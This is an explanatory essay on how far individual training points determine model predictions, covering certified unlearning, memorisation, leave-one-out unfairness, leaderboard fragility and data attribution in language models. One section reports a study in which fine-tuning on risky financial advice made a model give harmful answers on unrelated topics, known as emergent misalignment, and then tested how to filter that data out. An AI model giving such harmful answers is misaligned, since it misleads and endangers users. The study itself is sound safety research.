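Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, derive a separate limit for each training point. They consider plain gradient descent on a smooth, convex loss. At step k, leaving out point i shifts the update by d_{i,k}, the learning rate times the size of that point's gradient. With a suitable learning rate, each later step multiplies any existing gap between the two runs by at most c, which is 1 or less. After T steps, the parameters therefore differ from those of a run without the point by at most

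Bᵢ = Σₖ c^(T−1−k) · d_{i,k}

where k runs from 0 to T − 1. One training run yields these limits for all the points.

The method aims to delete a person's data after training. It runs a few more training steps without the data, then adds enough noise to hide the remaining difference between the resulting model and one that never had the data. In the experiment, the amount of noise required varied about tenfold between data points. The method guarantees how closely the result resembles a retrained model, but not that any predicted label stays the same.

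For a two-class linear classifier, however, the same numbers would give a lower bound on support size. Removing a group moves the parameters by at most the sum of its Bᵢ, so the margin on x changes by at most that sum times the length of x. We can use the familiar procedure of sorting and adding, with these guaranteed limits in place of estimates, and add the Bᵢ from largest to smallest until the total, times the length of x, reaches the margin. No group with fewer points than we added can flip the prediction.

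The argument fails for deep networks because small differences tend to grow during training, as in Jordan's experiment, which altered a single starting weight. Benarroch and colleagues avoid the problem by taking image features from a large trained network and leaving that network unchanged, so their guarantee does not cover the data used to train it.

### Certificates and standard networks

Training fifty networks on 1,000 images each and taking their vote is a different learning algorithm from training one ResNet-9 on all 50,000, so a certificate for the vote implies nothing about the single network.

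Levine and Feizi built a second system to withstand attacks that change training labels. Its voters share features learned from all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and each voter uses only the labels of its own group. With 1,000 voters, the system was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images, changing any 392 labels would not flip the prediction. In comparison, the earlier estimate by Ilyas and colleagues was that for half of the images, changing 35 labels was enough to flip the ResNet-9's prediction.

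A small certificate is also poor evidence of brittleness. With 50 voters, the certificate for a CIFAR-10 image could not exceed 25, and it assumes that every deletion changes a vote. The true support sizes for that ensemble could be in the hundreds.

There are few alternatives to these certificates for a standard network. Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient general method outside nearest-neighbour models and ensembles. Leave-one-out training would work in principle, but with random seeds the average margin is only an estimate, so the result would be a statistical judgement, not a proof. For a CIFAR-10 image that the ResNet-9 classifies correctly and whose estimated support is 250, showing that the prediction survives all 50,000 single removals would only raise the lower bound on its support size from 1 to 2.

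## What a small support shows about a prediction

It is tempting to read a small data support as a sign that a prediction rests on very little. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If a certain set R had been missing from the training data, the models would have misclassified x on average.
2. R is a tiny part of the training data.
3. Therefore the prediction depends on only a few training points.

The retraining check establishes the first premise, and counting the points establishes the second. The conclusion is true in one sense, because the members of R are jointly necessary. If the rest of the training data stays the same, models trained without any of R get x wrong.

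If R is the smallest such set, keeping any one of its members, along with all the training data outside R, is enough to keep the prediction correct. Suppose R has nine images. Removing all nine flips the prediction, but removing only eight of them does not, because those eight would then be a smaller support. This doesn't necessarily hold for the sets that searches usually report, which may contain more points than needed.

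The two premises do not imply that the points outside R hardly matter, that R explains the prediction, or that the prediction is probably unreliable, though people often read these claims into the conclusion.

### Thin margins and heavy points

A support can be small because a few training points have large effects or because the margin was close to zero to begin with. Three linear datamodels show the difference:

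| Margin | Largest weights | Support size | Margin ÷ support size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 each | 6 | 0.008 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 each | 201 | 0.01 |

In the first case, the four weights add up to 2.2, more than the margin, while the largest three add up to only 1.9. In the second, five removals bring the margin to exactly zero and the sixth flips the prediction. In the third, 200 removals bring the margin to exactly zero, so flipping the prediction takes 201.

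Only the first prediction depends heavily on a few images. In the second, there might be 1,000 images that each add 0.01 to the margin and 995 that each subtract 0.01. Removing any six of the 1,000 flips the prediction, and there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose them. Similarly, a candidate who wins an election by five votes would have lost if any six supporters had stayed at home, but no particular six decided the election.

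The second and third predictions depend equally evenly on their training images, yet one support is more than 30 times as large as the other. Support size alone therefore can't measure concentration. Dividing the margin by the support size helps. Removing the support lowers the margin by more than its original value, so the quotient is a lower limit on the average drop per removed point, even if the effects of removing individual points don't add up linearly.

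Ilyas and colleagues removed nine training images and changed a model's prediction for a photograph it had labelled "boat" with 71% confidence. No other class could have had more than 29%, so if the model used the standard conversion from logits to probabilities, the margin was at least ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9. Removing the nine images therefore lowered the margin by at least 0.1 per image on average, ten times the weight in the evenly spread examples. Half of the CIFAR-10 test images have supports of 250 images or fewer, but this figure is harder to interpret because it combines predictions with small margins and predictions that depend heavily on a few training images.

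### Confident predictions with small supports

Yang, Jain and Wallace compared the size of the sets they found with how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. The two were correlated, but many texts had a small set even though the classifier was moderately or highly confident.

A thin margin can't explain why removing a few training texts flips a confident prediction. In logistic regression, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, while a probability of 0.51 corresponds to 0.04. If removing ten training texts flips either prediction, those texts must shift the log-odds by an average of at least 0.22 each in the first case, but only 0.004 in the second. Confident predictions with small supports are therefore the best evidence in these experiments that some predictions depend heavily on a few training texts, at least where retraining confirmed the flip.

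A predicted probability comes from one trained model and does not reflect how that model might have changed if someone had collected slightly different data. Support size provides some of this information.

The classifier may have been almost undecided about the film review whose prediction one removal would have flipped, which makes the example less conclusive. Yang, Jain and Wallace consider the removed training review only superficially similar to the test review, which makes the prediction seem arbitrary, but they don't give the predicted probability. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 texts, removing one text changed the probability by 0.0007. If the effect here was the same size, a single removal could flip the prediction only if its probability was within 0.0007 of the threshold. The effect could be much larger if the two reviews shared words that few other training reviews contained,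 since one review could then largely determine the parameters for those words. Either explanation is possible, both for this review and for the essay about the cyclist.

### The worst set out of many

An obvious objection is that R describes a worst case, because it comes from searching a huge number of candidate sets for the most damaging one. Hu and colleagues compare most influential sets to adversarial examples, which are also worst cases, since someone has altered the input slightly to make the model fail.

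The objection affects whether a small support should surprise us, not the first premise, because a confirmed flip counts however anyone found R.

For regression, Konrad and Kuschnig's significance test checks whether a set of points has excessive influence for its size. In census data on 32,561 people, dropping the most influential 1% could raise the estimated coefficient for men from 0.062 to 0.099 or reduce it to 0.021, but neither change was excessive by their test. In a crime dataset of 1,994 points, dropping two points raised the coefficient for race by more than 22%, which was excessive (p < 0.001). Two further points pulled the coefficient the other way, and removing all four had no extreme effect.

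They also criticise an old rule of thumb that flags a data point if removing it changes a coefficient by more than 2/√N standard errors, where N is the number of points. The rule works for a point chosen at random but is too strict for the most influential point, whose influence is the largest of N draws and will often exceed the limit in ordinary data.

Without a similar test for neural networks, the fairest comparison is probably with the supports of other test images in the same search. If 95% of them have larger estimated supports, a support of 40 images is unusually small for that dataset and search.

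### The rest of the data and other supports

Training points outside R also matter, even when the support is small. In the first datamodel above, the four heaviest images contribute 2.2 to a margin of 2.0, so everything else contributes a net −0.2, which could be +50 from some images and −50.2 from others. R is necessary for the prediction given the rest of the data, but it is usually far from sufficient. A network trained on only the four images, for example, could not learn to recognise ten classes of object.

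A prediction may also have several supports with no points in common, as in the vote among five neighbours. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. Suppose a test image combines two rare features, the model learned each from a single training image, and it needs both to get the answer right. Removing either training image then flips the prediction, so each is a data support of size 1, and a search that stops after finding one would miss the other.

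If R₁ and R₂ are separate supports, the prediction depends on both. Finding a second support therefore doesn't refute the claim that the prediction depends on the first, but it does rule out calling either *the* basis for the prediction.

The overlap between supports also helps to distinguish a prediction that depends on a few heavy points from one with a thin margin. Suppose the fifth-largest weight in the first datamodel is 0.2 and the others are at most 0.1. Then only two sets of four images, {0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3} and {0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2}, have weights that add up to more than 2.0. Both contain the top three images, so only the fourth is replaceable. In the datamodel with a margin of 0.05 and 1,000 equal weights, every member of a support is replaceable. Listing a few alternative supports would therefore be more informative than listing one.

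### Large supports and broad evidence

If a small support doesn't always mean concentrated dependence, it is natural to hope that a large one at least means broad evidence. Duplicates show that it doesn't. In the original vote among five neighbours, the support size was 2. Adding two copies of the nearest A at the front gives

A A A A A B A B B A B

Six A's are now closer to x than the third B. Flipping the prediction requires removing all but two of them, so the support size is 4. The copies double the support without adding information about x.

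One remedy is to count distinct sources instead of points. If the nearest A and its two copies count as one source, removing that source and the next A leaves A B A B B as the five nearest points and flips the prediction, so the support size is again 2. This method requires deciding which points are copies, which is easy for identical files and harder for two photographs of the same truck from slightly different angles.

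A test image may have a very small support if it has only one near duplicate in the training set. The model classifies it correctly because it was trained on almost the same image, so its success is little evidence of how well it would classify a new photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodel weights to look for test images with near duplicates in the training set, and found a significant number in both CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs.

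A prediction can also have a large support because many training points share the same flaw. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier for cows and camels. In the training set, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the classifier learns the background faster than the animal. If each photograph has distinctive details, the classifier can use them to memorise the exceptions. It then fits the training set perfectly while still relying on the background for new photographs.

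Such a classifier would label a cow on grass correctly, and flipping that prediction might take hundreds of removals, because hundreds of training photographs link grass with cows. The support would be large even though the classifier had learned hardly anything about cows. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, and the pattern also appears in real data. On a set of celebrity portraits, standard training reached 95.6% accuracy on average but only 47.2% on the worst-performing group. Bayat and colleagues' training method, which gives more weight to held-out examples that a model misclassifies, reached 92.4% on average and 90.5% on the worst group.

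### When one person's data changes another's result

The smallest possible support for a correct prediction is a single point. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, consider what this means for people. Suppose a bank approves a car loan only because an unrelated customer's record happened to be in the training data. They argue that such a decision is unfair because it is arbitrary, even if the model treats every demographic group alike. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of x as

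max over i and k of |Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_{S∖i}(x) = k]|

where h_S is a model trained on S, S∖i is S without point i, and k is any possible label. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Unlike data support, the measure doesn't require a correct label, and it counts a change in probability even if the most likely label stays the same.

Testing every point would have taken too long, so they removed 100 randomly chosen points from each dataset (50 for face matching), one at a time. They kept the random seeds fixed and counted how many predictions changed at least once. The rate was about 7% for German credit records, 10% for predicting income from census data, and 77% for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In their introduction they write "up to 7%", which matches only the credit records among these three.

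One model predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree earned more than $50,000. Removing a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after eleventh grade from the training data reversed that prediction and changed 602 others, about 2% of the dataset in total. In another case, removing one person's photograph lowered the score for a match between two other people from 0.84 to 0.07.

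These results probably reflect unstable training more than anything about the people removed. Jordan's experiments showed that fixing the seeds doesn't isolate the effect of a deleted point. Black and Fredrikson themselves found that changing the seed had a similar overall effect to removing a point. The effect of changing the seed was larger for the credit records and a set of clothing images, and smaller for the census data and a set of brain recordings. The face-matching rate is the least certain because the seeds did not control how the program paired photographs during training.

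The experiment counted a prediction as changed if it flipped even once in up to 100 removals, which adds the same bias as stopping a flip test at the first flip. Even a prediction that comes out the same in 99% of training runs has a 63% chance of changing at least once in 100 independent runs. The definition avoids this problem by comparing probabilities, but the experiment compared single runs. If it had averaged over many runs, far fewer of these predictions would probably have had a support of size 1. But the experiment also tried only a small sample of the possible removals, so it may have missed the most influential people.

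The argument about fairness still holds despite this criticism. An applicant who lost a loan because of the random seed has at least as good a complaint as one who lost it because of a stranger's record. But the complaint is then that the decision was arbitrary, not that it depended on the stranger's record.

Linear models had far fewer changed predictions than deep networks, except in face matching, which was too difficult for them. On every dataset but the clothing images, all the linear predictions that changed had a confidence within 10 percentage points of 50%, so their margins were thin. Deep networks also changed some predictions they had made with more than 90% confidence.

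Black and Fredrikson prove that differentially private training keeps leave-one-out unfairness below e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most 10.5 percentage points. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, roughly doubled the number of predictions affected by such a removal in most cases.

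### Rare cases and memorisation

Some correct predictions can also depend on a single training point for good reason. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so even a large training set contains many subpopulations with just one example.

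Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ as

mem(i) = Pr[h_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[h_{S∖i}(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

An example's memorisation is how much more often models get it right when they have trained on it than when they have not. It is high when nothing else in the training set would have led a model to the right label.

In the simplest version of the theory, the labels are correct and a classifier can't do better than guess on a subpopulation it has never seen. Feldman shows that

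expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the classifier gets wrong)

where τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], n is the number of training examples, and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The probability that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once.

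For example, Feldman considers 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. The lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a classifier that does no better than guessing among ten classes on the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The same figures imply that about 8% of new test examples (17% of n times 0.47/n) come from subpopulations with exactly one training example. The best possible classifier gets these right, but it would have to guess without the one relevant training example, so each of these predictions has a support of size 1. A learning algorithm that avoided such brittle predictions would be less accurate.

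The classifier also has to memorise some useless examples. An example that appears once may come from a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n, which will probably appear again in the test data, or from one so rare that it never will, and one example isn't enough to tell which. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples can also look the same as useful rare ones during training, and that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example.

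*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, considers it unclear whether the theoretical results on the necessity of memorisation extend to more typical datasets. The best evidence that they do is in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of MNIST, another 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. They then looked for individual memorised training images whose inclusion raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

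| Dataset | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 together, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and training 100 new networks lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it due to those 888 images. The drop on the other 9,112 test images works out to about 0.2 points.

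This is strong evidence of concentrated dependence, but it isn't a count of small supports. Feldman and Zhang's threshold applies to how much removing a training image lowers the rate of correct classification, whether or not the usual prediction flips. If the rate for a test image falls from 95% of runs to 75%, the image counts as affected even though the usual prediction stays correct. If it falls from 52% to 48%, the usual prediction flips, but the drop is too small to count.

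Their figures also show that dependence on one training image is a weak sign that a prediction is wrong. Networks trained on the full training set got 72.1% of the affected images right, only slightly below the roughly 76.4% for all other test images implied by the overall accuracy of 76.1%. The selection raises the accuracy on affected images somewhat, because an image that networks always get wrong can't qualify. Still, rejecting all 888 predictions would mean rejecting about 640 correct ones.

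Feldman and Zhang also froze the features that one network had learned from all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, because most of the memorisation was already in the features. A search for a data support that retrains only the last layer could therefore miss most of a prediction's dependence on individual images and make the prediction seem much more robust than it is.

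Predictions that depend on individual training images may also be sensitive to other changes. In *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, Dam, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) compressed a CIFAR-10 network and found that training images had more influence, on average, on the test images whose predicted labels changed than on the others. The difference was in the same direction for every compression objective they tried, but was statistically significant for only two. A smaller network has less capacity for memorising rare cases, which would explain the pattern.

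### Contesting an automated decision

European data protection law provides some legal basis for the kind of challenge that Yang, Jain and Wallace want to support. Black and Fredrikson explain that it entitles loan applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and lets them contest the decision and request human review. A list of training examples whose removal would have changed the decision is at least concrete information.

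The existence of such a set can't be enough to overturn a decision. With the tweets represented as word counts, removing sets that averaged about 1% of the training data flipped 91% of the predictions. If such a set were enough, people could overturn nearly every decision, including the correct ones.

The challenge therefore has to rest on what is wrong with the training examples. A wrong label is a good reason, because the developer should correct it regardless of who benefits. The student who wrote about a cyclist could argue that the training essays are irrelevant, but that is a much weaker reason. If an essay about a memoir is irrelevant to one about a cyclist, so are most of the other 11,677 training essays, including some that raised the student's grade. Removing only the irrelevant essays that lowered it would be cherry-picking. It would be fairer to agree on a rule for excluding essays,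 apply it to the whole training set, and retrain, though the grade might then go up or down.

The method would also help people unevenly. The search found a set for only about one test essay in ten, so most students with a wrong grade would have no set to cite. And if a support is small because the margin is thin, the particular training examples hardly matter. The student's best argument is then that a teacher should read the essay because the grade was nearly a toss-up, which the predicted probability would already have shown.

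Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the training examples they find may have nothing wrong with them, and that a person has to judge whether the examples are accurate and relevant. They also have some sympathy for the view that nobody should use such models for decisions serious enough to need this kind of appeal.

A more modest use would be to send confident predictions with small supports to a human reviewer, who could check the few training examples in each support for wrong labels, near duplicates or misleading similarities. This would catch some cases that a check based on predicted probabilities would miss. It is unknown whether it would catch many errors, because Yang, Jain and Wallace did not test whether predictions with small supports are wrong more often than others with the same confidence.

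## Small and large supports in language models

A classifier's prediction flips when its margin falls below zero. With language models, people ask about a model's place on a leaderboard, a fact it gives in answer to a question, or a habit such as refusing certain requests, and each of these needs its own definition of a flip.

For a ranking, we can subtract the lower-placed model's score from the higher-placed model's. This difference works just like a margin.

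A model's answer about a fact counts as flipped when models retrained without the chosen documents usually no longer give the right answer. Researchers can rarely retrain often enough to determine this for a single fact, so they report the drop in accuracy across many facts. For a memorised passage, they check whether the retrained model still continues it word for word.

A language model's behaviour is usually measured as a rate, such as the share of answers that use bold type, so researchers have to choose a threshold that counts as a flip, for instance the rate before fine-tuning. The support size depends on that threshold. Training on less data can also weaken a behaviour no matter which examples are removed, so a targeted removal has to weaken it more than a random removal of the same size.

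### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each competitor i gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A lead of 0.2 means winning about 55% of the time. The fitted scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible, with each win counted as two wins and each tie as one win for each side.

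In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick searched for the few votes whose removal changes which language model ranks first. The training points are the votes, and the researchers refitted only the ranking model. They did not retrain any language model, so the results don't show how GPT-4 depends on its own training data.

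The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so the search can add up influence scores, as in the studies of economic findings. It starts with the two closest competitors on either side of a chosen rank, removes the votes that do most to keep them in order, and refits the model exactly to confirm that they switch places. Checking the first and fifth places on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

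In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, dropping two votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both previews of GPT-4. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the test and also tried reversing votes. The table shows how many changes each team found sufficient to replace the leader.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Dropped, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Dropped, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
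|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two counts for WebDev Arena differ tenfold. If both teams fitted the same ranking model, 179 is a loose upper bound from a search that missed a much smaller set. The teams may also have treated ties differently.

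In both of the dropped Chatbot Arena votes, the visitor preferred a much weaker model's answer to GPT-4's. One had asked how to package Python code and the other had asked for C++ project ideas. Huang, Shen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which GPT-4 preview was originally first. Their appendix shows that the January 2024 preview (0125) lost both votes. Deleting these losses would raise its score, so it was presumably second originally.

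The ranking is fragile mainly because the margin at the top is thin. When Huang, Shen and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Random removal of 1% typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of a standard error, so the top two must have been only about 0.07 standard errors apart, which is too close for their order to mean anything. After they deleted every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes, and after they deleted the models in places two to five, it required removing 63. Even 63 is only about 0.1% of the original votes, so near-ties don't fully explain the fragility.

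The site also publishes ranks that allow for sampling error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Dropping 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a harder test, in which the lower model must overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but only 19 dropped votes at the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena.

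MT-bench is much more robust than Chatbot Arena. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the better questions and judges explain the difference. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a clear leader more likely. A fair test would have expert judges compare the closely matched models from Chatbot Arena.

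### How many documents a fact depends on

Testing whether removing training data changes a language model's own output requires retraining the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this from scratch for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could produce exactly from the first. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model.

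Deleting only exact copies left new models that still completed up to 40% of the passages. Deleting every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage reduced this to about 1%. A search of the data for the sources of a few randomly chosen passages that models still completed found near duplicates every time. The passages that models still completed under the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

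For many passages, removing all the exact copies doesn't cause a flip, so those copies are not a data support. A support for such a passage has to include near duplicates, and it need not contain any exact copies. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of a recent text, with random tokens scattered through each. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original, although the intact text was not in its training data.

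*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a one-billion-parameter model. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, and a model trained without them still completed a significant fraction of them. The passages a model can complete also vary between checkpoints in ordinary training, so some flips in such experiments are probably due to chance.

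Famous texts are spread especially widely across training documents. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word matches covered 94% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. The researchers also found the lyrics in a program file and a restaurant review. Matches covered about 20% of a song by The Weeknd in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. These figures measure text overlap. Jha and colleagues did not retrain without the documents, and they warn that overlap doesn't prove a document caused a completion.

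In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million short examples, each labelled with the facts it states. They chose 50 ordinary facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. A total of 11,522 examples stated one of these facts, about 230 per fact. They removed those examples, retrained, and compared the accuracy with that of models retrained on all the examples, which averaged 86%. They then repeated this with sets of the same size chosen by other methods.

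| How the 11,522 examples were chosen | Share of the fact-stating examples included | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples stating the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Word overlap with the question | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, revised | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, revised | 28% | 46 | 14 |

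EK-FAC is a version of the influence formula that approximates the Hessian, which makes it practical for large networks. The examples selected by its revised form included fewer than a third of those that state the facts, yet removing the selected examples did five times as much damage as removing every example that states the facts.

The last column, which covers other facts of the same kind, partly explains this. Yu and colleagues found that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model how to answer a type of question at all, so removing them makes it worse at the whole type. But the drop on the 50 facts was about three times as large as the drop on the other facts, so most of the damage was specific to those 50.

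The 11,522 examples are 0.7% of the training data and were selected for 50 facts at once, so their number is a loose upper bound on the support size of any fact that flipped. Removing only 2,000 examples, or 40 per fact, lowered accuracy by 20 points. Planted falsehoods can require even fewer removals. In the *DATE-LM* experiment, removing ten examples per person or thing made the falsehoods appear less often.

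### Removing a behaviour

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours instead of facts. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, on 25,000 example conversations. To save computing time, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

They studied seven behaviours: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each one they wrote 100 test questions and had another language model grade the answers. They scored all 25,000 examples in four ways:

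- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence from gradients.
- A probe, a simple classifier, looked for signs of the behaviour in the model's internal activations.
- An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- An AI judge read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

Researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples ranked by each scoring method, retrained the model, and compared the results with removing the same number of examples at random. For most behaviours, no method beat random removal. About 50 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the 2,500 top-scored examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

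The exception was refusal, which decreased when Rosser and Lee removed the examples chosen by the probe or the judge. Fine-tuning a model only on coding problems did not make it refuse more, but adding the top-scored refusal examples to its training data did.

A basic test of the scoring methods used a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mix.

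| Examples removed by | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

This shows that the judge and the probe can recognise a large, uniform block of bad data. It is weaker evidence that they can find 50 relevant examples among 25,000. EK-FAC hardly did better than chance. Its 1.7-point difference is about what sampling alone would produce with 800 answers per model.

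Commenters on the post raised further doubts. One ran a quick replication and found that removing bold type from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it, whereas Rosser and Lee had stripped bold from their data without any effect. In the replication, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original measurement, so fine-tuning would explain much less of the bold. The commenter warned that the two set-ups might differ in subtle ways. Another pointed out that OLMo's earlier training included much data resembling the fine-tuning set.

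### Diffuse support or a failed search

When a behaviour survives the removal of its top-scored examples, its support may be large, with thousands of examples each contributing a little. Alternatively, a small support may exist, but the scores ranked the wrong examples highest.

A search can easily miss influential examples and make support look more diffuse than it is, as the revised scores of Yu and colleagues show. Removing 11,522 examples chosen with TRAK as published lowered accuracy by 8 points. A small change to the formula increased the drop to 40 points on the same facts and data. The revised scores leave out the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This factor is part of the gradient of the training loss, which influence scores normally use. If training has raised p to 0.99, the factor shrinks the score a hundredfold, so the examples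 the model has learned best nearly disappear from the ranking.

Large supports are also harder to find. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first 88% of the time. With 50 per fact, only 7% of its top 50 documents were right. More generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of changing a language model's training data.

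Rosser and Lee's AI judge may have been poorly suited to finding examples of bold type. Its instructions were to ignore an example's topic, look for indirect signals such as deference to the user, and give ordinary helpful answers a score of zero.

One of their experiments supports the diffuse reading without relying on any scores. They fine-tuned the model once on coding problems alone and once on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours appeared both times, although bold type, validating feelings and refusal were weaker with coding alone. Training only on coding problems removes all the other data, including nearly all the conversations about politics or feelings. If a behaviour still appears, its support is very unlikely to be a small set of conversations on those subjects.

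Rosser and Lee favour a third possibility, also consistent with the same experiment, that the behaviours were there before fine-tuning. On this view, earlier training had already produced an assistant-like character with these habits, and almost any fine-tuning data brings it out. The partly trained model gave usable answers only 14.5% of the time, and 49% after fine-tuning, so a behaviour could seem to increase just because the model answered more questions properly. When Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", some of the behaviours rose to the fine-tuned level without fine-tuning.

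If that is right, the 25,000 examples may contain no support for these behaviours, large or small, because the relevant data came earlier. Retraining only the last layer of Feldman and Zhang's image networks had the same limitation. To test this, Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removals on a version of OLMo from before the stage with assistant-like data. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

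### Why retraining checks are rare

The retraining check would settle many of these questions, but it takes far more computation for language models than for small image classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 33.6 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that training takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about nine days on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The 160 training runs of a guided search would take the same chip about four years for one passage.

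Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but time and money still limit what researchers can test. Retraining took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project. They removed examples in successive steps for only one behaviour and one scoring method, because each curve took more than two hours to produce. Yu and colleagues retrained a 300-million-parameter model with eight random seeds for most of their removal sets, and consider such checks prohibitively expensive for large models.

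*Train Once, Answer All* reduces the compute needed per experiment by combining many experiments in a single pre-training run, each with its own changes to the data and its own measurements. The experiments must not interfere with one another, so when the researchers deleted the memorised passages, they also made sure that no other experiment put them back. Sharing a run makes it practical to test one removal for each of many passages. A search for the smallest set would still need a new run whenever the next removal depended on the last result.
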